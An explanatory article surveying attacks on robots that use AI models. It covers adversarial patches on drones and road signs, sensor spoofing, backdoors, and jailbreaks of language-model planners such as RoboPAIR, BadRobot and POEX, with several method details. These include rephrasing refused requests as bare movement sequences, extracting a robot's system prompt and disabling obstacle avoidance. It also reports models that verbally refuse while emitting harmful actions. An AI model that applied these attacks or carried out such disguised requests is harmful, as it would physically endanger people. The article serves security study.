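# Taking control of robots through weaknesses in their AI components

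## What does it mean to take control of a robot through its AI?

Many robots now use trained models to interpret camera images, turn a spoken request into a series of steps, or convert those images directly into movement. An attacker who exploits one of these models can gain some control over the robot. The attacker might show the model a misleading picture, word a request to get around its safety training, or tamper with the examples it learned from. The motors, the network and the operating system may all still work as intended. Ordinary hacking instead exploits weak passwords, unprotected messages and faulty software. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that an attacker who can manipulate information the model trusts may never need access to a motor controller.

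Published attacks vary in how much control they give the attacker. Some make a robot arm miss a cup, while others let a stranger give a robot dog one order after another. Telling these apart requires some idea of how a robot turns a request into a movement.

### From a request to a movement

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smart home for testing household robots. In one example, someone tells a robot, "Wash my shirt." The robot has to load the shirt into the washing machine and close the door. It can then start the cycle by pressing buttons or by sending the machine a command over the home network.

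The robot's cameras and microphones record its surroundings, and gauges in its joints measure the arm's position. A perception stage turns these raw signals into a usable description, such as a shirt on the chair and a closed washer door. The planner combines this description with the request and produces steps, such as going to the chair, picking up the shirt, and opening the door. In recent robots, the planner is often a language model or a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text). A learned policy takes the current step and the latest images and outputs the next small movement. The motion controller converts that movement into motor commands that the arm can physically follow. As the arm moves, the cameras record the changed scene and the cycle repeats.

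Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, write the same chain as four functions:

- observation: o = P(s), where s is the state of the surroundings
- plan: p = G(u, o), where u is the user's instruction
- action: a = Π(o, p)
- motor command: c = K(a, x), where x is the robot's own current state

In this notation, the instruction u is an input only to the planner, so a malicious request has to pass through the plan to reach the motors. The observation o is an input to both the planner and the policy, so a doctored scene can mislead either or both. Because the motion controller K receives neither u nor o, it can reject a movement the arm cannot make, but it cannot check whether the movement is the one the user wanted.

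Middleware carries the messages between these stages. A common example is ROS, the Robot Operating System, a messaging framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Anyone who can write messages into it may be able to send movement commands without manipulating a model. Many robots also depend on outside services, such as a language model that runs in a company's data centre.

The stages run at different speeds. In the experiments of Pyo and colleagues, the planner ran once every five seconds of simulated time. Each time, it received the instruction, images from the head and wrist cameras, the elapsed time and a record of its earlier steps. It then issued a new step, continued the old one, waited, ended the task or called an appliance. The policy worked on the current step between these updates. Human operators who steered the robot through whole tasks took 130.5 seconds on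 average, over about ten steps. At that pace, a planner would receive new images about 26 times during one household chore, and each time an object or text that an attacker had left in the room could influence its output.

### Separate stages or one merged model

Engineers traditionally built a robot's perception, planning and control as separate modules. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin et al., 2026) describes a move from this design to vision-language-action (VLA) models, learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. In a VLA model, a visual encoder converts the images into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movement. Some decoders output one movement at a time, while others output a "chunk", a short sequence of movements computed from a single observation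 of the scene.

In practice, some designs fall in between. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes monolithic models such as OpenVLA, in which a single network turns images into actions, from hierarchical ones such as π0.5, in which a planning component passes simple actions to a separate policy. The system in *Hi Robot* (2025) is also hierarchical. Given a request for a vegetarian sandwich, a vision-language model works out the next step and a lower level performs it. The planner in *VP-VLA* (2026) produces steps as simple as "pick up the cup" and "close the drawer".

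A hierarchical robot produces a plan in words, which a separate program or a person can read before the arm moves. A monolithic VLA model may never produce such a plan, which makes the merged design attractive to an attacker. Merging also combines different weaknesses in a single network. According to Li and colleagues, doctored images enter mainly through the visual encoder, while the language model has the same susceptibility to manipulative text that researchers already know from chatbots. The motion controller usually remains separate, between the model and the motors.

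### How attackers reach the models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation to make a model give a wrong output. With an image, the attacker typically calculates how each pixel affects the output, changes the pixels in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeats. An adversarial patch is a computed image that an attacker can print and stick on a wall or a washing machine. The robot's camera picks up the patch, which takes effect in the perception stage or, in a VLA model, in the visual encoder. *From bits to atoms* (2026) calls perception the first security boundary because planning and control rely on its output.

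Sensor spoofing and adversarial instructions are both related to the adversarial example. In sensor spoofing, the attacker sends a false physical signal, such as laser pulses that make a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) register an obstacle where there is none. With adversarial instructions, the attacker changes the movements that a VLA model outputs by making small, plausible edits to the wording of a task.

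A jailbreak is an input that makes a model carry out a request it was trained to refuse. It arrives through the channel meant for the user's instructions and usually targets the planner. A jailbreak succeeds on a chatbot once the forbidden text appears, but on a robot it succeeds only if the model accepts the request, the planner produces a plan that serves it, and the robot has the skills and physical reach to carry out the plan. Liu and colleagues argue that counting every missing refusal as a success therefore systematically overestimates the danger. Gong and colleagues describe systems that refuse verbally but perform the unsafe action anyway, so a verbal refusal doesn't prove that the robot is safe either.

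Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. For example, someone tapes a note to the washing machine, the camera captures it, and the planner treats it as an order. An adversarial patch can also be a piece of paper, but Liu and colleagues distinguish the two attacks. A patch corrupts what the model perceives. With an injected note, the model reads the text correctly but treats it as if it had the owner's authority, so better perception would not prevent the error.

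A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker may add altered demonstrations to the training data (data poisoning), or may alter a finished model and then distribute it. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from jailbreaks by timing, since a jailbreak manipulates an unchanged model while it runs, whereas a backdoor changes the model beforehand and stays inactive until triggered. The trigger can be a word, a household object or a particular position of the arm. Good performance on ordinary tasks is little evidence that a model has no backdoor, because attackers design backdoors to leave that performance intact.

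### Four degrees of control

Disruption is the lowest degree of control. The attacker makes the robot fail or stop but does not choose what it does instead. For example, the household robot freezes in the middle of the room with the shirt in its gripper. The FreezeVLA attack causes this kind of paralysis with altered images.

Redirection means making the robot do a specific thing the attacker has chosen, such as putting the shirt in the oven. FlyTrap, a published example from outside the home, is an umbrella with a special pattern that makes a camera drone fly closer than it should to the person holding the umbrella.

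An attacker who has command of a robot can give it a series of different orders that it carries out, such as fetching the keys and then opening the front door. RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, is designed to achieve this degree of control. Its targets included the Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese maker Unitree.

System takeover means the attacker can run any program on the robot's computer, usually with administrator (root) rights. They could copy camera footage while the robot is idle, or replace the planner and keep their access after a restart.

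Command takeover and system takeover give an attacker different powers, though people easily confuse the two and headlines often do not distinguish them. Someone who has jailbroken the planner can order only what the robot's skills allow, within the motion controller's limits, while someone with root access can replace the software that imposes those limits. Neither the jailbreak nor the patch gives access to the robot's files by itself.

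The more common mistake is to treat a failed task as a takeover. Robots often fail without being attacked. Pyo and colleagues trained two VLA models for their simulated home and ran each alone, with a planner, and with a planner that could also operate appliances over the network. No combination completed any of the 120 test episodes, even though there was no attacker. Even with perfect plans and network access to the appliances, over 90% of the failed runs stalled at moving to the right place, grasping an object or working a door. An adversarial patch on the virtual washing machine would have shown a 100% failure rate even if it had no effect, so a failure rate under attack is meaningful only when compared with the rate without an attack.

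It also matters what the robot did instead. Liu and colleagues propose two measures of attack success that build the attacker's aim into the definition. Let N be the number of test tasks and Gₐ the attacker's goal, and let the square bracket count 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it does not:

P-ASR = (1/N) Σ [plan i satisfies Gₐ]

E-ASR = (1/N) Σ [final physical state i satisfies Gₐ]

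P-ASR measures how often the attacker got the desired plan, and E-ASR measures how often the attacker got the desired physical result. In a hypothetical attack meant to make a robot put a shirt in the oven instead of washing it, the robot drops the shirt in 90 of 100 attempts, puts it in the oven in 3, and washes it correctly in 7. The usual measure counts every ruined task, so it gives a success rate of 93%. The E-ASR is only 3%, because it counts only the attempts in which the attacker redirected the robot as intended.

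There is a physical reason to expect such gaps. Ma and colleagues stress that small errors grow as they travel round the loop of perception, decision and action. A slightly wrong movement shifts the camera, which then gives a slightly wrong view, and the next movement is worse. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can let the errors grow, but one who wants it to put the shirt in the oven has to keep steering them toward that result while the robot's view changes with every movement, which is probably much harder. Disruption can still do serious harm if the robot stops at the wrong moment.

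### What the attacker knows and where the attacker stands

Researchers label attackers white-box, black-box or gray-box according to how much they know. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same labels for attacks on machine learning in general. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and watch outputs. A gray-box attacker has knowledge somewhere in between, but researchers use the term loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it to someone who knows the architecture or the list of available skills, while Gong and colleagues apply it to someone who can see some of the model's internal signals. Two gray-box results may therefore rest on quite different assumptions.

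Attackers often do not need to break in to get white-box access, because the developers of OpenVLA, π0 and several other robot models have published them for anyone to download. An attacker can compute a patch on a downloaded copy and then needs only a moment near a robot that runs the same model. If the owner has retrained the model or keeps it secret, the patch may not work on the robot.

An attacker's knowledge is therefore separate from their position. Some attackers can speak to the robot or type into its app, and they may be its legitimate users. Others can place an object in the robot's view, which nearly anyone can do in a shop or on a street. A supplier of training data or of a ready-made model is in position long before the robot reaches its owner. An attacker may also be on the robot's network, for instance between the robot and a language model in the cloud, and rewrite messages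 in transit. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle attack.

Research has covered these positions unevenly. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involved corrupted images or other sensor signals, 16 involved the supply of models and data, 15 involved the user's instructions, and 10 involved text or objects that the robot reads correctly. Only 6 involved middleware, networks or outside services. Some studies are counted in more than one category. Theracked numbers reflect what researchers find convenient to test rather than what attackers are likely to try.

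| Attack route | Stage attacked | Access needed | Degree of control sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor spoofing | Sensors | Signal equipment within range; sometimes black-box | Disruption or redirection |
| Adversarial patch or altered object | Perception, or a VLA model's visual encoder | An object in view; often white-box to compute it | Disruption, sometimes redirection |
| Adversarial instruction | Learned policy | Influence over the wording of the task; white-box or black-box | Disruption or redirection |
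| Jailbreak | Planner, sometimes a VLA model | Permission to instruct the robot; usually black-box | Command |
| Indirect prompt injection | Planner | Text in view or in a document the model reads; little knowledge of the model | Redirection |
| Backdoor | Any trained model, before installation | Control of training data or of the supplied model; usually white-box | Redirection when the trigger appears |
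| Man-in-the-middle or forged messages | Middleware and cloud links | A place on the network | Redirection or command |
| Flaw in ordinary software | The robot's computer | A service the attacker can reach; no knowledge of the model | System takeover |

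## Can an attacker steer a robot by deceiving its perception?

A perception error affects a robot's movement only if the robot responds differently because of it. A household robot that mistakes a blue shirt for a grey one will probably wash it anyway, so the attacker gains nothing. An attacker gets control when a simple rule links what the robot detects to how it moves. For example, a camera drone follows the person it is filming, a delivery robot goes around an obstacle, a car brakes at a stop sign, and some drones land on a printed marker. An attacker who knows the rule can work out which detection would produce the movement they want, and then what object would cause that detection.

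The rule also limits what the attacker can make the robot do. Someone who deceives a drone that is following a target may be able to draw it closer, but cannot order it to photograph a neighbour's garden. Of the four degrees of control, deceiving perception allows disruption or redirection, but not command.

### Computing a pattern that works from many viewpoints

Researchers computed early adversarial examples for a single image, and these often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. According to *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), some researchers therefore dismissed physical attacks as a threat. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) proposed a solution called expectation over transformation, in which the attacker simulates many views of the object and looks for the pattern that works best on average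 across them.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used the same idea on road signs. They searched for the change δ to a sign's surface that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y′ ) ]

- x is one photograph of the sign, and E is the average over many such photographs, taken or simulated at different distances, angles and light levels.
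- f is the model under attack, and y′ is the output the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45".
- J is the loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to y′.
- M is a mask that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, because an attacker cannot repaint the sky behind it.
- T shifts and turns the pattern so that it sits correctly on the sign in each photograph.
- ‖M·δ‖ measures how large the change is, and λ sets how heavily its size counts against it.
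- NPS, the non-printability score, rises when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

The attacker adjusts the pixels step by step, as with any adversarial image, but samples a new batch of views at each step. This requires white-box access to the robot's model or a similar one.

The attacker minimises an average, so the finished pattern can still fail from some angles. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern optimised to make an image classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times, and a turtle twice. A baseball optimised to be labelled an espresso was labelled one in only 59 photographs. The researchers also found that covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

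Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to pass for graffiti. A classifier they had trained themselves gave the wrong label they had chosen for every image taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The car only carried the camera, and the classifier was not connected to the brakes, so the experiment did not test how a vehicle would respond to the error.

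The classifiers also received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign in the scene first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection using data that Eykholt's group had shared. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that they had extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector. An attacker can use the same optimisation to target the movements of a learned policy instead of a label. A sign with written text needs no optimisation because it works through the meaning of its words.

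### An umbrella that pulls drones closer

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked a drone's whole chain from camera to movement. Many camera drones can follow a person automatically. The user marks the person on a screen, and a model called a single-object tracker stores that image of them and draws a box around the best match in each later frame. The drone turns to keep the box in the centre and flies forward or backward to keep it the same size. A shrinking box normally means the person is walking away, so the drone flies forward.

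The attacker opens an umbrella and points it at the drone. The pattern printed on the umbrella makes the tracker draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone then approaches until the box has grown to its original size.

Simple camera geometry gives the distance at which it should stop. A person of height h at distance d has an apparent height of f·h/d in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. A drone that starts at distance d₀ tries to maintain the apparent height f·h/d₀. If the tracker reports only a fraction r of the true apparent height, the drone advances until

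r·f·h/d = f·h/d₀, which gives d = r·d₀

A tracker that reports half the true height therefore halves the distance, for example from 12 metres to 6. The drone then stops approaching because the reported height is back at its original value. To bring the same drone within half a metre, the tracker would have to report 1/24 of the true height.

Xie and colleagues derive a theorem of the same form with one extra factor. Their pattern shrinks the box relative to the umbrella, not the person, so the final distance is d = k·r·d₀, where k is the umbrella's size divided by the person's. With a 1.2-metre umbrella and a 1.7-metre person, k is about 0.7, and a box half the height of the umbrella would bring the drone from 12 metres to about 4.2.

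However, the paper defines r as a ratio of areas, while its proof treats r as a ratio of lengths. Halving both the height and the width of a box cuts its area to a quarter, so halving the area reduces the distance only to about 71% (the square root of one half), not to half as Xie and colleagues say. Their scores on recorded images, which use area thresholds, therefore somewhat overstate the threat, but the distances they measured in physical tests are unaffected.

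The geometry also explains the design's "progressive distance-pulling". Xie and colleagues computed some patterns over a simulated approach in which the umbrella fills more of the image at each step. As the drone gets closer, its camera resolves finer detail in the pattern and the box shrinks further, so the drone keeps approaching instead of settling at a new distance.

They tested this first on a drone they had built themselves, with full knowledge of its tracker. For safety, a person carried the drone forward, instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size. This shows where a following drone should end up but leaves out wind, braking and the risk that the drone loses its target on the way. They tried four trackers from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Patterns with the progressive design, which they made for two of the trackers, brought the drone within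 0.5 metres every time, while patterns without it never did.

Every pattern also brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in all the trials. This is less impressive than it sounds because, if the seven starting distances were evenly spaced, four of them were already 9 metres or less.

The tests on commercial drones were real flights, ten for each model, and the team had no access to the drones' software.

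| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 8 of 10 |

Success was judged by the drone's final distance, so these figures measure the physical result the attacker wanted, not just a tracking failure. In separate demonstrations, Xie and colleagues caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in repeated tests, and the Mini 4 Pro's control screen showed the box contracting onto part of the pattern. The approach therefore seems to have been caused by the pattern, and not just by the umbrella hiding the person. Ten flights give only a rough estimate,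 however. A result of 6 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 30% to 80%.

The progressive design produced every close approach in the white-box tests, but the only printed umbrella that worked on the commercial drones did not use it. That umbrella's pattern looks roughly like a standing person, which probably helped it work on trackers it had not been made for. In tests on recorded images against such trackers, patterns without the progressive design scored 13.1% on average, compared with 4.0% for the progressive ones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two small drones crashed because they lack checks on the tracker's output that the Mini 4 Pro has.

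An attacker could use a simpler method and print a photograph of themselves on the umbrella. In image tests against trackers known to the attacker, such photographs scored 36.0%, while the optimised progressive patterns scored 53.6%. With an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place, the photographs fell to 12.6% and the patterns to 34.0%, so optimisation helps most when the attacker cannot choose the setting in advance.

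### Stickers that led a Tesla into the wrong lane

A car that steers between lane markings also follows a predictable rule. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, describes two ways of exploiting this rule that it tried on a Model S running software from 2018.

The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line. Patches around the line made it disappear from the car's display, but a driver would probably have noticed even the smallest change that worked. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the model on many broken and partly covered markings, which made it good at recognising damaged lines.

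The researchers then tried to create a fake lane line, because a model that can recognise a line from a few fragments might also mistake a few marks for one. Adding three small squares to a camera image was enough for the model to detect a lane with high confidence. They then put small stickers on the road surface at an intersection and drove towards them with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-keeping function, switched on. The lane detector treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, and the car steered into the lane for oncoming traffic.

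This was redirection, since the stickers determined where the car went. According to Keen Security Lab, the car relied only on the camera's lane detection to decide where to steer, and it could have rejected the false line if it had checked for oncoming lanes. The same report describes steering a Tesla with a gamepad after breaking into its computer, but the sticker attack did not require a break-in. The researchers demonstrated the sticker attack at a site they had prepared and gave no success rate.

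MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* reported that a Tesla spokesperson called the attack unrealistic. In a statement quoted in The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla stressed that the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings. That is a weak defence, because such an attack works by altering the surroundings, and anyone can reach a public road. A better defence is that the driver is supposed to be watching and can take over, but a robot that drives without supervision would not have that protection.

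### What later tests found on newer cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published road-sign attacks work on cars sold to the public. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, whose makers keep the recognition software secret. They used publicly available detectors to compute three attacks, printed the results, and placed them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. All three attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, aim to stop the car from recognising the sign.

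Of the 30 combinations of attack, public detector, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs. The other two, one of which used the sticker attack, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. Overall, 6.67% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph, on the roof of a car park, and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car responded to it. Three runs are also too few to rule out an unreliable attack, since one that works a third of the time would fail all three in about 30% of cases. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that a high success rate on research models will carry over to a commercial car. The experiment tested only signs, so lane stickers like Keen Security Lab's might still work.

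Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for many of the failures. They showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. The cars' software apparently stores a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work the whole time the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once.

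A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the car has n separate chances to detect a sign and the attack works at each with probability q, independently of the others:

- chance of hiding a real sign: qⁿ
- chance of creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only 35% of the time, while a false sign that works just 10% of the time at each succeeds 65% of the time. The true gap is probably smaller, because a pattern that works at 20 metres will usually also work at 19. But Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less once they accounted for the car's memory of signs it had already detected, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They tested only hiding attacks on the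 cars, so the advantage of false signs remains a prediction.

### Do tracking over time and extra sensors defeat these attacks?

A common objection is that a trick that works on one image should fail in practice, because robots compare each frame with earlier ones and combine the camera with other sensors. The sign tests support this for attacks that hide something. The drone tests fit it less well, because the umbrella stays in view and the tracker already uses earlier frames. A tracking box that shrinks gradually looks much like one around a person walking away.

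Xie and colleagues tested their patterns against three published methods for detecting inconsistencies over time. PercepGuard checks whether a box changes shape and moves as a pedestrian's would. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of the ordinary attacks, but for only 2.8% after the researchers optimised the pattern to imitate a pedestrian's box. VOGUES compares the tracker with a separate person detector and an estimate of the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4%, which is lower than the 66.3% rate at which an ordinary umbrella set it off. VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement, and it missed a simulated attack at every alarm setting.

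Evading the defence reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most about ten percentage points on any of the trackers. However, these tests used recorded or simulated data and assumed that the attacker knew both the tracker and the defence. An attacker who has to guess which check a drone uses would have a harder time.

Extra sensors help if they measure the thing the attacker is falsifying. A rangefinder on a following drone would measure the true distance to the umbrella, so the drone could keep a set minimum distance. The Tesla in Keen Security Lab's test also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these are of little use for finding a painted line. Likewise, LiDAR can detect a road sign but would struggle to read the speed limit on it. Even when sensors do overlap, combining them doesn't guarantee protection. The earlier research that Xie and colleagues cite includes an attack designed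 for cars that combine cameras with LiDAR.

Engineers must also decide what the robot should do when its sensors disagree. If it stops, an attacker who can make the sensors disagree can disrupt the robot even if they can't redirect it. Stopping is usually better than driving into oncoming traffic, but it can be dangerous for a drone, which has to land wherever it is.

### False signals need no flaw in the AI

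Additional sensors also give attackers more targets. Sensor spoofing makes the data false before it reaches any model, unlike a patch or a patterned umbrella, which causes the model to misinterpret an accurate camera image.

An attacker can make a LiDAR detect a false obstacle 10 metres away by sending a laser pulse that reaches the sensor about 67 billionths of a second after its own pulse leaves, which is how long a real echo would take. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of satellite signals, and strong enough counterfeit signals can shift the result. If a hovering drone's calculated position shifts 10 metres east, the drone will fly 10 metres west to correct the apparent error. An attacker can steer a drone this way even if it has no trained models.

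We can tell the two kinds of attack apart by imagining that the robot had a perfect model. The umbrella would stop working, but the false GPS signal would still move the drone. Training a model on more images cannot correct a false position either. A successful spoofing attack is therefore evidence that the robot is vulnerable, but not that its AI is. Gong and colleagues list sensor spoofing among the threats that robots faced before they had large trained models.

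Some attacks fall between the two kinds, such as aiming sound at a camera's hardware to cause errors in the vision model that processes its images. An attacker can also combine the two kinds. Xie and colleagues chose their 6-metre threshold because it is the working range of an attack that projects light into a drone's pair of depth cameras. The umbrella brought the DJI Mini 4 Pro within 6 metres in three of ten flights, but the team did not carry out the light attack.

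## Can a robot that plans with a language model be talked into harmful acts?

A robot that plans with a language model can receive any request a person can put into words, and it can work out steps for tasks that nobody programmed in advance. Someone who gets it to accept harmful requests may therefore be able to command it, ordering one act after another. An attacker who fools a drone's tracker has less control, because they can exploit only the rule that links the tracker to the propellers.

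Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but in published tests this training has often failed to stop a robot from acting on them. Sometimes the attacker only had to reword the request, and in some tests from 2026 the researchers used no trick.

### How a language model moves a robot

A language model outputs text, so engineers give it a list of functions that the robot's software can already perform, such as walking a given distance, sitting down or taking a picture. They put the list in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before any user input. Robey explains in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that the model then translates a spoken or typed request into code that the robot can run. The code is usually a short sequence of function calls, which ordinary software carries out in order.

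A jailbreak can therefore make the robot run only the functions on the list. The model may invent a function with a plausible name, but the robot has no code to run for it.

No function on the list is harmful in itself, though. Walking forward is safe in an empty corridor and dangerous when someone is in the way. Ma and colleagues argue that checking an action once in advance cannot establish that it is safe, because its results can vary greatly with the physical situation.

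Unlike a chatbot, a robot can decline a request aloud and still carry it out, because many robot planners produce both a sentence to speak and a set of function calls for the motors in each reply. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows GPT-3.5-turbo apologising and declining to attack a person with a knife while including the movement of the knife towards the person in its function calls. The software runs the calls regardless of the spoken sentence unless engineers add a check that compares the two.

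Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training relies mostly on ordinary language, so models examine code-like output less strictly. They define a jailbreak with two checks, S_L for the robot's words and S_A for its actions, each equal to 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it is not. A jailbreak has occurred if

S_L × S_A = 0

This definition is too broad for measuring control, because an insult from a motionless robot would satisfy it. The reported success rates, however, count harmful actions.

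Attacks designed for chatbots often get a planner to accept a harmful request, but the robot cannot carry out the resulting plan.

### RoboPAIR, an automated search for jailbreaks

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, adapted a chatbot attack called PAIR, which sets language models against one another in a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a request meant to obtain a chosen harmful result.
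2. The target model, which in this case is the robot's planner, replies.
3. A judge model scores the reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak).
4. The attacker model receives the request, the reply and the score, and writes a new request.

PAIR worked poorly on robots. Its requests tended to produce stories or explanations instead of actions, and when the planner did write code, the code often called functions that did not exist or ignored obstacles in the room.

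RoboPAIR adds robot-specific instructions and a syntax checker. The instructions give the attacker model the robot's function list and examples of harmful actions, and tell the judge to take the code into account. The syntax checker is another language model that scores from 1 to 10 whether the functions in the reply are on the robot's list. The loop stops when both the judge and the checker give a 10. If that does not happen within ten rounds, the researchers use the attempt with the highest score.

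The researchers compared RoboPAIR with simpler methods: asking directly, asking again after a refusal but describing only the movements, and placing the direct request inside a fixed, hand-written template. For each system, they chose seven harmful acts and tried each act five times with each method.

| Method | Dolphins driving model | Jackal with GPT-4o | Unitree Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
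| Asking again with fewer details | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| Hand-written template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

These counts measure different things. Dolphins is a driving model from the chip company Nvidia that answers questions about short traffic videos. An attempt on it succeeded if the model wrote a plan to do something like drive through a crowded crossing, and no car moved. The Jackal is a small wheeled research robot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. An attempt on the Go2, a robot dog, counted only if the dog physically did what the researchers had asked. The researchers tested the Jackal and the Go2 on the same seven acts, which included blocking a fire exit, entering a forbidden zone and colliding with a person.

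Of the three, only the Go2 was a finished consumer product with its maker's own planner. Robey and colleagues call their attack on it black-box because they could reach its model only by speaking to it. But first they got the robot dog to recite its system prompt, which listed 24 movement functions. They then ran RoboPAIR on OpenAI's models with a copy of that prompt and read the resulting requests aloud into Unitree's phone app.

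RoboPAIR's perfect score is misleading about how hard these robots were to jailbreak, because asking again with fewer details worked almost as often. That method succeeded in 101 of 105 attempts across the three systems, compared with 105 for RoboPAIR. Three of the four failures involved getting the Jackal to watch people secretly. Robey and colleagues themselves ask whether jailbreaking such robots requires an automated attack. RoboPAIR's two additions to PAIR do matter to an attacker who relies on automation, since PAIR succeeded in only 31 of 105 attempts.

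The planner refused requests that described a harmful act, then performed the act when asked again as a series of movements. Delivering a bomb, for example, required only walking forward a metre and sitting. Asking again may hardly seem like an attack, since a robot dog ought to follow such commands, but the earlier request was still in the conversation, so the planner had the information it needed to connect the two.

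### Switching off the obstacle avoidance

Robey and colleagues wrote short sequences of function calls by hand and read them to the Go2 robot dog inside their template. They devised this method themselves rather than finding it with RoboPAIR, and it worked in all 35 attempts. One of the Go2's functions turned its obstacle avoidance on and off. For the collision task, they combined switching it off with walking forward, so the dog would walk into whatever was in its path.

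A jailbreak normally leaves the robot's lower-level protections in place, but here the maker had included control of one of them in the planner's list of functions. An attacker who controls only the planner can remove a safeguard if the planner has permission to do so, so what is on the list matters as much as the model's willingness to refuse. On the Jackal, by contrast, the planner could not bypass the function list or alter the sensors and other parts that do not learn.

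### Spoken requests and plans that fail

BadRobot, the work of Zhang and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can only speak to the robot, as any user might. Its requests go no further than the planner, unlike voice attacks that reach the robot's operating system. Zhang and colleagues wrote 277 harmful requests for physical acts and tried three ways of presenting them:

- A contextual jailbreak asks the planner to play a character without scruples.
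- A safety-misalignment attack exploits the gap between words and actions by insisting that the reply include a complete set of function calls.
- Conceptual deception describes the movements that cause the harm without naming the harm.

With GPT-4-turbo as planner, direct requests produced harmful actions 25% of the time, and the three attacks raised this to 83%, 66% and 65%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 24% to 45%, 54% and 49%. Ordinary chatbot jailbreaks collected from the internet worked less often than direct requests, at 1% to 14%. With these jailbreaks, the model often accepted the request but stopped responding as a robot controller.

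Zhang and colleagues then ran the system on two robot arms, with 35 requests for each attack. The arms carried out the harmful command in 68.57% of the attacks on average, compared with 22.85% when the researchers asked directly.

In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined why harmful plans fail to run. They scored each plan on whether the model had accepted the request, whether the plan was harmful, and whether its steps made sense for the robot. On one small open model, an existing chatbot attack succeeded every time by the usual measure, but only 54.67% of the requests led to a plan that was both harmful and executable. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, treats getting an executable plan as the central difficulty in jailbreaking a robot.

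POEX's own attack appends about ten words to a harmful request. To find them, the attacker compares two versions of the model, one with safety rules in its system prompt and one without. The attacker looks for the added words s that minimise

L = −cos( h_safe(d + s), h_free(d) )

Here d is the harmful request, and h is the list of numbers that the model's last layer produces after reading its input. The cosine is largest when the two lists point in the same direction. Minimising L therefore makes the model with safety rules process the request much as it would without them. The calculation requires white-box access, although words computed on one model can also work on others. Lu and colleagues allowed only English words so that a speech recogniser could pick them up.

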